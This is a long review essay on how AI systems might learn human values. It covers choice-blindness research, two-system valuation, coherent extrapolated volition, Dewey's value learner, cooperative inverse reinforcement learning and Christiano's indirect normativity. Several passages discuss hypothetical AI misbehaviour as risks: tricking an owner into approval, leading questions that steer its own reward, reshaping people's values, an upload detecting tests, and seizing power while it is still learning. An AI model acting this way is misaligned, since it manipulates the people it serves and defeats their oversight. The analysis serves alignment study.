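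Deliberate training on human data has helped in some cases. Researchers have collected people's judgements of which pictures are most alike and used them to adjust vision models, which then learned new categories from fewer examples and performed better on unfamiliar images. Training on brain recordings has been less successful. *BIRD* (2025), which proposes a method that needs no recordings, describes the earlier gains in robustness as moderate and notes that they did not extend far beyond the training data. Researchers who tried to improve language models with brain scans of people making moral decisions found no effect, though they may have used too little data.

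Brain data also has to compete with simply asking people. Speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second, while the best methods for reading the human brain in the roadmap's survey convey well under half of that. Recordings would be most useful for things that people can't put into words. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) warns that if the recordings prove useful, developers will have a stronger incentive to collect brain data outside clinics and laboratories.

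None of this tests the cases that matter most for a powerful AI. One reader told Sotala that the worry was about options people have never considered, such as those advanced nanotechnology would open up, rather than familiar kinds of suffering. Brain scans can't show how people classify something they can't yet imagine. Sotala presented the idea as only part of a solution, since an AI could share human concepts without caring about the things humans care about.

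### What neuroscientists would copy and what they would leave out

The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues covers all three approaches and several others, including better tools for inspecting AI systems. They concede that humans are an odd model for safety, given human wars and prejudices, and recommend copying only selected features, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. This is sensible, but it gives up the main attraction of emulation, which is that nobody has to know which features are worth having or whether they work without the rest.

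Later work has mostly extended the agenda. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) proposes that AI systems should act, combine parts into wholes and remember particular events in the ways the brain does. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who also worked on the roadmap, suggests that the social instincts that let people domesticate animals could inspire ways to align AI. The roadmap gives the example of dogs, which read human signals well because they share much of our social machinery. But people held most of the power when they domesticated dogs, and a highly capable AI would reverse that relationship.

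### Human drives in a mind with far more power

People mostly behave well among others who can punish or shame them. Byrnes presents the resulting worry as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that many people want admiration, and a superintelligence with the same desire could brainwash everyone into adoring it. Byrnes's own honesty seems to depend partly on imagining the shame of being caught in a lie, but a superintelligence could tell lies that nobody would ever catch.

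The optimist replies that fear of being caught can't be the only motive. Byrnes will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public, and feels bad about lying even when the other person wouldn't much mind. That looks more like pride in being honest. People can also care how a cartoon character would judge them, even though a cartoon character can't be brainwashed into approving. On corruption, the optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The pessimist suspects that pride fades without real social contact.

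Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme power, but only if they develop in the right way. This seems reasonable, but the evidence is thin. Lee is only one ruler and, as Byrnes notes, did not have absolute power. No human has ever had as great an advantage over everyone else as a superintelligence would have. The roadmap suggests that human-like rewards could limit an AI's ambitions, just as water stops being rewarding once a person is no longer thirsty. But some human rewards, such as money, can keep their appeal long after a person has enough.

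Byrnes expects that uploads would face the same imbalance of power, so emulation doesn't avoid the problem. Developers could test how an upload behaves when it believes it is in control, and upload someone else if it behaves badly. But they would have to deceive it, as Emma's makers do, and a clever upload might suspect a test.

Byrnes's favourite plan tries to avoid giving the AI so much power. The AI would be a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that loves understanding things, takes pride in explaining them honestly, and tells people how to handle the risks of AI while leaving the decisions to them. Its honesty would develop from an innate dislike of confusion, much as a person who loves wine may come to take pride in being a connoisseur. Byrnes thinks this is safer than training an AI to win people's approval, because an AI can learn to seem honest more easily than it can learn to be honest.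 He still expects the plan to fail, and prefers it only because the alternatives look worse.

Byrnes plans to study next why personalities differ. Some people tell the truth when it is unwelcome and others say whatever pleases their listeners, and he suspects that much of the difference comes from the strength of their innate drives. Until somebody can explain that difference, a designer who copies human drives won't know which kind of person the AI will resemble.

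## The case that designers must first learn how people come to value things

Byrnes wants to copy the innate drives behind kindness, partly because the values that adults build on them look too complicated to decipher. Muehlhauser and Helm want researchers to decipher those values anyway. Their 2012 chapter deals only with AI that people design from scratch, so a brain scan can't supply the machine's values. They argue that neither asking people what they want nor watching what they choose is good enough, because people often misreport their desires and their choices come from competing systems in the brain. But cognitive scientists might learn to separate those systems, and one of them might contain values that people would endorse if they understood how they make choices.

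### Asking people what they want

The chapter's best-known evidence comes from *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On three trials per person, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) as they happened, and at most 26% when swaps they identified in a later interview are included.

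Most people explained a choice they had not made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, emotional and detailed as the others. Some explanations mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had. Among the people who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

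Muehlhauser and Helm report that people praised a woman's smile after choosing a solemn face. The example in the text of the original study is the reverse. Someone who had chosen a smiling woman was holding a photograph of a solemn one, and said they had chosen her because she smiled. The original choice still influenced this explanation, so not every explanation was invented.

The chapter adds a case from research on split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres can no longer exchange information normally. An experimenter showed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, and the patient got up and walked away. When the experimenter asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. This answer came from his left hemisphere, which had not seen the word. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" on the left side of the brain that makes sense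 of whatever the person does, and NEJM Clinician connects this idea to the face experiment. The case shows that a brain can produce a sincere but false explanation, but not how often this happens in people whose hemispheres communicate normally.

Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from this evidence that people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's, and are often wrong.

Later experiments also found that people seldom object to a swap. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) reports that participants in Singapore noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), the rate for adolescents was about 10%, but it rose to more than half when the researchers asked afterwards, which suggests that some people notice a swap and say nothing.

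Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this directly. They ran the task on a computer, with eight swaps in 30 trials, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Up to 33 of the 41 had noticed swaps without reporting them. Participants' pupils widened at the swapped pictures whether or not they reported the swap. Of the ten people who never reported a swap, nine had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

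The results were less clear when 23 other people chose between faces, as in the original study. They later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils widened even at swaps they never identified, but that doesn't show they knew what had surprised them. Some choice blindness for faces is therefore probably real. This is weak evidence that people don't know what they want, because the choice between two strangers' faces matters little. Someone who mixes up two photographs may still know that they want their children to be safe.

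The newer study also suggests that people asked about their values may knowingly give false answers. Eight of the ten people who never reported a swap said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen even though they knew they had not chosen it. An AI interviewing them would have recorded those false answers. Asking can also change people's preferences. In Singapore, participants' preferences shifted towards the faces they believed they had chosen, but the shift lasted only minutes and was gone days or weeks later.

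The chapter's evidence on moral judgement has held up worse. It cites studies in which people's judgements changed when they were near freshly baked bread, when a room contained foul-smelling spray too faint to notice, or when they felt clean. These are priming studies, which test whether a minor cue can influence people without their realising it. Researchers have tried and failed to repeat several such studies, including work on cleanliness and moral judgement. A designer who trusted this research in 2012 might have built an AI that gave less weight to the moral judgements of people who felt clean, to correct for an effect that may not exist.

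In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) propose that researchers identify the findings about human values on which many others depend, and replicate those findings before anyone bases the design of an AI on them. Some of the disputes they list are too basic for a single replication to settle, such as whether emotions are innate programs or something people mostly construct through social inference.

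### Watching what people choose

If people's reports are unreliable, their choices might be a better guide. Economists describe a consistent chooser as someone who always picks the option that scores highest, on average, on a utility function, the economists' equivalent of a reward function. Real people don't choose this consistently and may, for example, reverse a choice when the same options are worded differently.

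For decades, economists held that people at most behave *as if* they were calculating utilities. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the surprise when neuroscientists found neurons in the primate brain whose firing rates encode the expected value of each available action. The brain then chooses the action with the highest value, or sometimes the first one whose value passes a threshold. More than one process contributes to these encoded values, so reading people's values from the brain may be harder than the finding suggests.

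Model-free valuation raises the value of an action whenever a reward follows it, without representing why the action worked. Model-based valuation uses a model of the world to predict where each action would lead and how good that would be. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* compares the model-free process to a look-up table, which gives fast answers but is slow to correct when the world changes. Someone whose office has moved may plan a new route on Sunday and still drive towards the old building on Monday.

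In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) used a game now known as the two-step task to separate the two processes. A player first chooses left or right. In the version described in *Active inference and the two-step task*, each option leads to its usual destination 70% of the time and to the other one 30%. At the destination, the player makes a second choice that may win a reward. The chances of winning change gradually during the game.

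Suppose left usually leads to a blue room and right to a green room. A player chooses left, lands in the green room against the odds, and wins. A purely model-free player will tend to choose left again, because a reward followed that choice. A model-based player who wants to return to the green room will switch to right. In most experiments, people's choices have looked like a mix of both strategies.

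Given this mixture, Muehlhauser and Helm conjecture that each person may have something like a hidden utility function in the model-based system, but that behaviour expresses it inconsistently because other systems also influence what the person does.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the pantry owner's planning system gives a bowl of fruit a value of 6 and a bag of Doritos 4, while the habit system gives the fruit 2 and the Doritos 9. If both systems have equal weight, the Doritos win by 6.5 to 4. On a calmer day, planning might have 80% of the weight, and the fruit wins by 5.2 to 5. The planning system ranked the fruit first both times, even though an observer sees someone who can't make up their mind.

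In 2004, Nielsen and Jensen published practical algorithms for learning a utility function from inconsistent choices. Their method assumes noisy rationality, so it treats the inconsistencies as random. Muehlhauser and Helm would instead attribute them to the other valuation systems, and use neuroscience to predict when and how far those systems overrule planning. This is an improvement for cases like the pantry, where the lapses follow a pattern. But the knowledge of those systems would have to come first, because an observer who sees only the final choices can't subtract the effect of habit without knowing how strong it was.

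### How the two-system picture has held up

Researchers still widely use the distinction between goal-directed and habitual learning. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) describes separate neural systems for the two as the prevailing account of how people learn from rewards. But neuroscientists have become less confident about what the two-step task measures.

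Model-free learning may not be the same as habit. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) points out that model-free learning depends entirely on how rewarding the outcomes are. A habit in the traditional sense persists regardless of the outcome, as when someone keeps reaching for a light switch that no longer works. *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence* (2025) finds the distinction useful but says there is limited evidence linking model-free control to habit.

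Researchers using this task may also mistake one strategy for the other. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women* (2023) describes earlier work in which players relied mostly on planning when a story about magic carpets explained every part of the game. Much of the apparently model-free behaviour in other experiments may therefore have come from people who were planning with a wrong idea of the rules. Conversely, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, showed that small changes to the task can make a purely model-free learner produce the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

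The systems also seem to interact before the moment of choice. Daw, Gershman and colleagues had already suggested that the systems exchange information before then, and *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022) describes recent findings as favouring interaction during learning.

All this makes the hidden utility function harder to recover. In the pantry example, the observer needs separate numbers for habit and planning. But if planning helps train habits, habit's score of 9 for Doritos may partly reflect many earlier plans, such as a decision that a hard week deserved a treat. And if people plan more than the early experiments suggested, more of their inconsistency must come from planning. The chapter notes that the brain usually encodes value relative to a changing reference point, such as what someone is looking at or already owns. Nobody has shown that these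 shifts affect only habit.

The conjecture could still be true, and Muehlhauser and Helm offered it only as a possibility. But it depends on the planning system being more consistent than the person's choices, and the two-system research doesn't establish that.

### Defining what to look for

Researchers who could separate the systems would still need to know what a value is. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) offers a definition. It begins with the problems of defining values as preferences, which show what a person would choose but not why.

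People can choose against their own wishes. In one test, young children point to either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the tray they *don't* point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five anyway. Someone who inferred their preferences from these choices alone would conclude that they prefer two treats to five. Neuroscientists also distinguish wanting something from liking it, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other.

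Preferences also give little guidance in new situations. American law traditionally held that landowners controlled the air above their land without limit. The aeroplane raised the question of whether they could forbid flights. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. An AI that knew only that people preferred unlimited ownership could not have predicted this. It would have needed to know why they cared about owning land, and that a plane high overhead took almost nothing away from them.

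Sotala's definition borrows from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes the reward an agent gets now from the value of a situation, meaning the reward it can expect from there on. The brain can't learn the value of every situation separately, so it groups similar ones into concepts. On this account, human values are concepts that have taken on a positive or negative feeling because the person has received rewards in the situations they cover. Some concepts keep this feeling after the original reward has gone. Someone who spent happy childhood days fishing with a grandparent might come to love rivers for their own sake.

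An AI could use this definition by first learning what a particular person finds rewarding, then mapping which concepts have come to feel good or bad to them. It would use the map to predict how they would judge new situations, including the AI's own actions. If the person would object, based on their present values, to a plan to rewrite their brain, the AI would not carry it out, however happy they would be afterwards. This would rule out changing what people want, as the Golem Genie does.

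Sotala acknowledges that the framework was too vague to make new predictions and could not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires. The brain may also contain several learning systems, in which case the proposed link between reward and value would need more work. He also gives liking priority over wanting based on intuition rather than brain data. His intuition is that the things people enjoy matter more than mere compulsions, and many people would agree.

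In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) divide human values roughly into values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and thousands of years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use Panksepp and Biven's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. They propose that an AI begin with these as rough assumptions about what moves people, then refine them by observation. Better starting assumptions could let it learn from fewer examples and so do less damage while learning.

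Sarma and Hay give the example of a domestic robot that cooks the family pet because it has noticed the animal's nutritional value but not the family's attachment to it. A robot that already expected mammals to form bonds of care would probably need much less evidence to leave the pet alone. But Sarma and Hay also observe that some farm animals are both companions and food. The seven systems don't determine which animals people may eat, so the robot would still have to learn this from the family and its culture.

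They also hope that a better understanding of shared values would dissolve some conflicts. If one friend wants Indian food for the spices and another wants Italian food for the noodles, both may be happy with Thai. This conflict is easy to resolve because neither friend minds what the other eats, whereas people who disagree about religion or abortion often do mind what others do. The shared systems include rage and fear, so learning what people have in common may also reveal more reasons for conflict.

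The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped introduce inverse reinforcement learning, emphasizes how people think more than what they feel. Sarma and Hay quote one of his principles, that a machine should learn about human values by observing human choices. Russell adds that the machine must interpret those choices in light of people's cognitive limits. A chess player who makes a losing move usually wants to win but has failed to look far enough ahead. A machine that calculates the whole line of play, and assumes that the player did too, will infer that the player wanted to lose.

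This approach needs psychology more than brain scans. The machine needs data on how far ahead people look, what they forget and which options never occur to them, all of which experiments can measure. But a losing move in a game might come from a player who didn't look far enough ahead or from a parent letting a child win, and data on how far people look ahead won't always be enough to tell the two apart.

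### Which choices count as values

The main objection to the programme is that neuroscience describes how people make choices, but not which of those choices express their values. Even if researchers could separate planning from habit perfectly, they would still need a reason to treat planning as the better guide to what people value. A gambler can plan a trip to the casino, and a kind person may help a stranger out of habit. An AI that treated habit as interference might conclude that the gambling reflects a person's values and the kindness does not. Observing behaviour alone runs into the same problem, as *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* argues.

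Muehlhauser and Helm favour the model-based system because they think people might endorse its verdicts on reflection, and they take reflection as the standard. Philosophers call this an ideal preference theory of value, which holds that what matters is what someone would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish to have. In two of the chapter's examples, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and a sociopath named Anthony reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. Each could revise their desires in light of their principles, and vice versa, until the two fit together. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to humanity as a whole.

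This reply openly supplies a normative assumption, which seems better than hoping to find one in the brain. It also gives cognitive science a sensible role, because predicting what Mary would conclude after long reflection requires a good model of how she thinks.

But it fits awkwardly with the chapter's evidence. Reflection partly involves giving reasons, and the chapter has just argued that people invent reasons for choices and moral judgements whose causes they can't see. Sotala discusses a case the psychologist Jonathan Haidt used to show this. An adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately call this wrong. Many give the risk of birth defects as their reason, and have to be reminded about the contraception. If moral reasoning usually defends a verdict intuition has reached, more time to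 reflect may only produce better defences.

Haidt allows that reasoning can do more when intuitions conflict. Someone torn about abortion may go back and forth between thinking about the fetus and thinking about the woman until one side feels right. Sotala suspects that an AI could simulate this process. But he notes that the result might depend on the order in which a person considers their dilemmas, since the intuitions that lose one argument may be weaker in the next. The same person could then reach several different sets of reflective values, and nothing in the brain would mark one of them as correct.

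If there is no single correct endpoint, Sotala sees an opportunity for an AI to nudge people towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, provided that they approve of the nudging based on their present values. Without that condition, the AI would be doing slowly what the Golem Genie does by rewiring people. Even with it, a person's consent may depend on how the AI puts the question.

Muehlhauser and Helm leave similar questions open, including which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to extrapolate and how far different people's values would converge. They expected philosophers and mathematicians to work on these alongside neuroscientists. Some of this research may not have to come before the AI. Sotala thinks that designers could define what counts as a source of reward and leave the AI to discover each person's sources, which would greatly reduce what designers need to learn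 in advance.

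## The case for letting the AI learn about human minds itself

Sotala would leave the AI to discover what each person finds rewarding, but only after researchers had settled what a value is. Other proposals delegate much more. The argument behind them is short:

1. What people value depends on facts about their minds, and these are facts about the world.
2. An AI powerful enough to need good values will be better than its designers at discovering facts.
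3. Designers can therefore leave this research to the AI. They only have to specify what it should look for and make it act on what it finds.

Yudkowsky came to think that the AI should learn about human minds itself, partly because he thought any list of values that people wrote down would leave too much out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagines that human psychology has 245 components and that designers give an AI rough copies of ten. The AI would disregard the other 235 and might, for instance, keep people from harm by taking away their liberty. An AI that studies people for itself doesn't depend on its designers having noticed all 245 components.

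Delegation also lets the AI use later evidence to correct early mistakes. An AI that had read the studies on cleanliness and moral judgement for itself could have dropped their finding when replications failed.

One LessWrong contributor argued that what people value can be discovered through study, using the example of an imaginary species of intelligent aliens whose values and biases are unlike ours. If the aliens cooperated and thousands of brilliant people studied them for generations, the researchers would probably come to understand what the aliens value. Scientists discover physical laws in much the same way, and mathematicians have an idealised description of that process. The contributor hoped that somebody could specify the study of values just as precisely and give the specification to a machine.

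The hard part is the specification. Researchers proposed at least four between 2004 and 2016, and they differ greatly in how much the designers must already know about people.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so handing him box A would not really help him. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is box A but his *volition* is box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

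The AI is supposed to do the same for all of humanity, on much harder questions:

- It gathers knowledge about people, which might include complete readouts of their brains or only approximate models of their minds.
- It works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together".
- It looks for wishes on which these extrapolated people agree. This isn't a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%.
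- It acts on the agreement, and needs much less of it to prevent something than to bring something about.

In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up the reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The AI itself had to tell Fred's motive from his rationalisation, which the choice blindness experiments suggest people often can't do for themselves.

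Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to notice when an extrapolation had become unreliable, and suggested three quantities it could track. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

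The designers must supply the procedure that turns knowledge of Fred into a conclusion about what Fred would want. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the *dynamic* and describes its workings as "something complicated". A procedure can be called an extrapolation of volition without being one. For example, a program could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and decode the waving of its leaves to determine what he wants, and no fact about Fred's brain would make the program stop.

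The first version of the dynamic doesn't have to be perfect, because the AI can use it to work out which version people would prefer, and then switch to that one. But Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The first version must be precise enough for engineers to build and good enough to answer extremely complex questions. Yudkowsky allows that different starting points might lead to different final versions, each of which would select itself if the AI used it to ask the question again. The programmers' choice of starting point could then affect the outcome permanently, although Yudkowsky thought they deserved no more say than anyone else.

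In December 2005, Hibbard, whose own plan Yudkowsky had criticised, criticised Yudkowsky's in turn. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) points out that Yudkowsky's plan relies on a mature superintelligence to discover human values but doesn't say what values guide the AI while it matures. Hibbard argues that brains and evolution both rely heavily on reinforcement, and that a learner needs something to reinforce it from the start. Hibbard also doubts that humanity's extrapolated wishes would ever converge. Under Yudkowsky's plan, the AI would shut down harmlessly if they didn't, but Hibbard replies that this wouldn't stop other people building AI by other methods.

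The objection about development is more serious. The AI needs some standard of conduct during the years it is still learning about people, and that standard can't come from research it hasn't done yet.

### Dewey's value learner

Yudkowsky described a procedure in words. Daniel Dewey gave the idea a formula. In Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, the AI has no single utility function. It has a pool of candidates and updates its confidence in each as evidence comes in. In simplified form, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

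Σₛ p(s | e, a) × Σᵤ u(s) p(u | s)

The symbols mean the following:

- *e* is everything the AI has observed and done so far.
- *s* is one possible complete history of its observations and actions, including the future ones.
- p(s | e, a) is the probability of that history, given the evidence so far and the action under consideration.
- *u* is one candidate utility function, and u(s) is the score it gives to that history.
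- p(u | s) is the probability that *u* is the right candidate, judged by everything that happens in history *s*.
- Each Σ is an instruction to add up the results, over all histories or over all candidates.

Suppose the smart pantry works this way and is weighing two hypotheses about its owner, with invented scores for each. On the first, the owner wants as many Doritos as they can eat, so large bags score 10 and small bags 4. On the second, the owner wants only an occasional treat, so large bags score −10 and small bags 6. If the pantry assigns the two equal probability, large bags have an expected score of 0 and small bags 5. The pantry does better by asking the owner first, because an honest answer would let it order the right size. Subtracting 1 point for the bother, asking has an expected score of (10 + 6)/2 − 1 = 7, so the pantry asks before ordering.

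Averaging also makes the pantry more careful. If it gave the first candidate a 60% probability and couldn't ask, large bags would score 2 and small bags 4.8, so it would order small bags even though, by its own estimate, the owner probably wanted large ones. A participant in *Superintelligence 21*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, noted that when children work out what an adult is trying to do, they seem to settle on the single most likely goal rather than average over several.

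The reading group's guide compares a value learner to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't yet know what she needs. It contrasts this with reinforcement learning. If an AI's owner calls some of its actions "friendly", a reinforcement learner may come to care about hearing the word and be willing to trick the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else it cares about, so tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable.

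This holds only if the designers get p(u | s) right. Suppose they define the right candidate as whichever one the owner's answer supports. The pantry can predict that the owner will say yes if it asks, "Shall I get plenty of your favourite snack?" This leading question guarantees that the first candidate counts as right, so it scores 10 − 1 = 9 and beats the honest question. If the designers instead define the right candidate as the one that matches what the owner actually wants, the leading question is useless, because the pantry learns nothing from a yes it was certain to get. After asking it, the pantry would order small bags and score 5 − 1 = 4.

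*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) is about the risk that an AI will influence what it is taught. In an extreme version from a LessWrong discussion, an AI believes that something is bad if and only if a human says so, and kills all the humans so that it never hears them say it. One reading-group participant doubted that a value learner could avoid this kind of behaviour, because forcing a supervisor to say "friendly" fits the training examples as well as being friendly does. Another replied that a forced "friendly" isn't accompanied by the friendliness the word is evidence of. Both seem right. The formula allows the AI to distinguish the word from actual friendliness, but somebody has to write a p(u | s) that does so.

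For the AI to learn what people value, its designers need at least a rough theory of how people's words and actions depend on their values, and a pool of candidate utility functions that includes a good enough one. If the right function isn't in the pool, no amount of evidence will lead the AI to it, and the reading group's participants asked why anyone should expect designers to include it. A pool of every function that a computer could calculate would be safer against this omission, but the designers would then have to choose a starting probability for each function.

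### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In Dewey's pantry example, the AI has to think of asking by itself, whereas Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the person as a partner who is trying to teach it. They argue that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has two flaws. First, the robot adopts people's reward function as its own, so if it watches them in the morning and infers that they want coffee, it will want coffee too. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of getting people what *they* want. Second, the standard method assumes the person is simply doing the task as well as possible, but someone who quickly makes coffee while a robot watches is teaching it rather badly. A good teacher would show it where the spare coffee is and let it ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

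"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models value learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches what the human does. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although nobody has programmed either as a goal.

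In one example, the human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, a number from 0 to 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If they ignore the robot, they will make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that they prefer staples, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. So the human does better by acting against their preference. In the best joint strategy, they make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An observer who assumed that people always choose what they most want at the moment would misread the human throughout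 that range.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching on a simulated robot that had to navigate a grid where some squares were worth more than others. In an ordinary expert demonstration, the demonstrator goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest. In a teaching demonstration, the demonstrator visits the other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did reliably better after the teaching demonstrations. The "human" in these tests was also a program, so the results don't show that people teach this way.

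Designers have to supply a lot in this framework. They specify the set of possible rewards and the prior over them, and as with Dewey's pool, the robot can't learn a reward that the set leaves out. They also choose how rational the robot should assume the human to be, which is set by a single number, λ, in the grid experiment. At λ = 0, the robot treats the human's behaviour as random and learns nothing from it. At very high values, it assumes the human acts perfectly, and then many different rewards predict exactly the same path, so it can't tell them apart. The robot did best with a value in between. This is the assumption of noisy rationality again, and it is a separate question whether anyone can choose such a model without a theory of human error.

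The framework also assumes that the human knows θ, but someone who explains a choice they never made doesn't know it perfectly. The best joint strategy also assumes both players have agreed on it in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

Later work has removed some of these limits. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to solve the game with exponentially less computation and relaxed the requirement that the human be rational. But if the human isn't assumed to be rational, someone still has to describe how the human does behave.

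Like Dewey's formula, the game treats the right answer as fixed while the AI searches for it, but people revise their values. London and Mohseni (2025) point out that the best arguments for maximising expected utility depend on the agent having stable values. In their model of bargaining, agents that refined their preferences tended to do better than those that didn't, and so did the agents they bargained with. If such changes are often improvements, an AI that treats every change in a person as noise around a fixed θ will miss important improvements in what that person values.

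### Christiano's indirect normativity

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to avoid nearly all of this. Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for specifying how to find a goal instead of specifying the goal. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, does so in these steps:

1. Collect detailed data about one person, for example with brain imaging.
2. Define H as the simplest mathematical model that fits the data. H then behaves as the person would.
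3. Define T as an ideal computer with no limits on its speed or memory, and let H use it for as long as H likes.
4. Tell the AI to pursue whatever H finally decides on, called U.

Steps 2 and 3 only define a goal, and nobody has to carry them out. Similarly, "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" defines a number, though no one will ever count those primes. Mathematicians can estimate that number very well without counting, and the AI would estimate what H would decide in the same way. It could be fairly sure, for instance, that H would not approve of torture.

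This design treats the person as a black box. The AI doesn't need to separate habit from planning or values from mistakes. It only has to predict what the person would say after thinking for as long as they wanted, with all the help they wanted. The smart pantry showed that prediction without explanation can go badly wrong, but it was predicting what its owner would eat. Predicting what the owner would say after thinking about the Doritos for a long time would have served them much better.

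When Christiano summarised the idea in a LessWrong post, *formalizing value extrapolation*, readers suggested ways H could go wrong. One said that a person shut in a box for life to answer a single moral question would become resentful and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that with unlimited computing power, H would probably begin by making a very pleasant place to work and creating some company. The reader answered that someone with that much power might never get to the question. Small early choices about the environment could also change the person's character, and so the answer. Christiano also worried that anyone who finds an infinitely powerful computer will realise that they are hypothetical, and may start to care more about hypothetical people.

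Other readers doubted that the AI could make any use of the definition. If designers gave it only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, the code would still define U, because an unlimited search would find the matching data. But a real AI couldn't do that search, so it would learn nothing about torture from the code. A definition can therefore identify the right goal without giving the AI any idea of what that goal is. Christiano replied that the AI could ask people, or borrow the models they already have of one another. His critic wondered what it could usefully ask when nobody knew how to define "torture" formally. That objection seems weaker now than it did in 2012, because language models can discuss torture sensibly without a formal definition.

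Hibbard's worry about development also applies here. Until the AI has some idea of U, all it has to guide it is the knowledge that more resources would help it find out what U is. One reader thought that it might destroy the existing world at this stage and become friendly afterwards. Another thought that an AI clever enough to take over the world for H's sake would also realize that H would want no one hurt in the process. Much depends on whether the AI learns how to take over before it learns that H would want no one hurt.

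The designers still have to choose a person, collect the data and describe a computer. This task looks small, but the simplest model that fits the data can identify the wrong thing. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) gives the example of a universe with very simple laws, where the shortest description of a person's behaviour might be a description of the whole universe, which reveals nothing about the person in particular.

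The personal blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) points out further decisions that modelling H requires. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, so perhaps H should never be hungry. But knowing what hunger is like may be part of why people care about those who suffer, so perhaps H should feel hunger but make no decisions until it has eaten. Whoever builds the model has to choose, and the choice could change the answer H reaches over centuries of simulated thought. The author complains that the proposal replaces the question of what is right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which nobody has any intuitions.

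Christiano told LessWrong's readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. He presented the proposal as the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. People criticised it, as he had hoped they would when he gave them something definite to respond to.

### Checking what the AI reports

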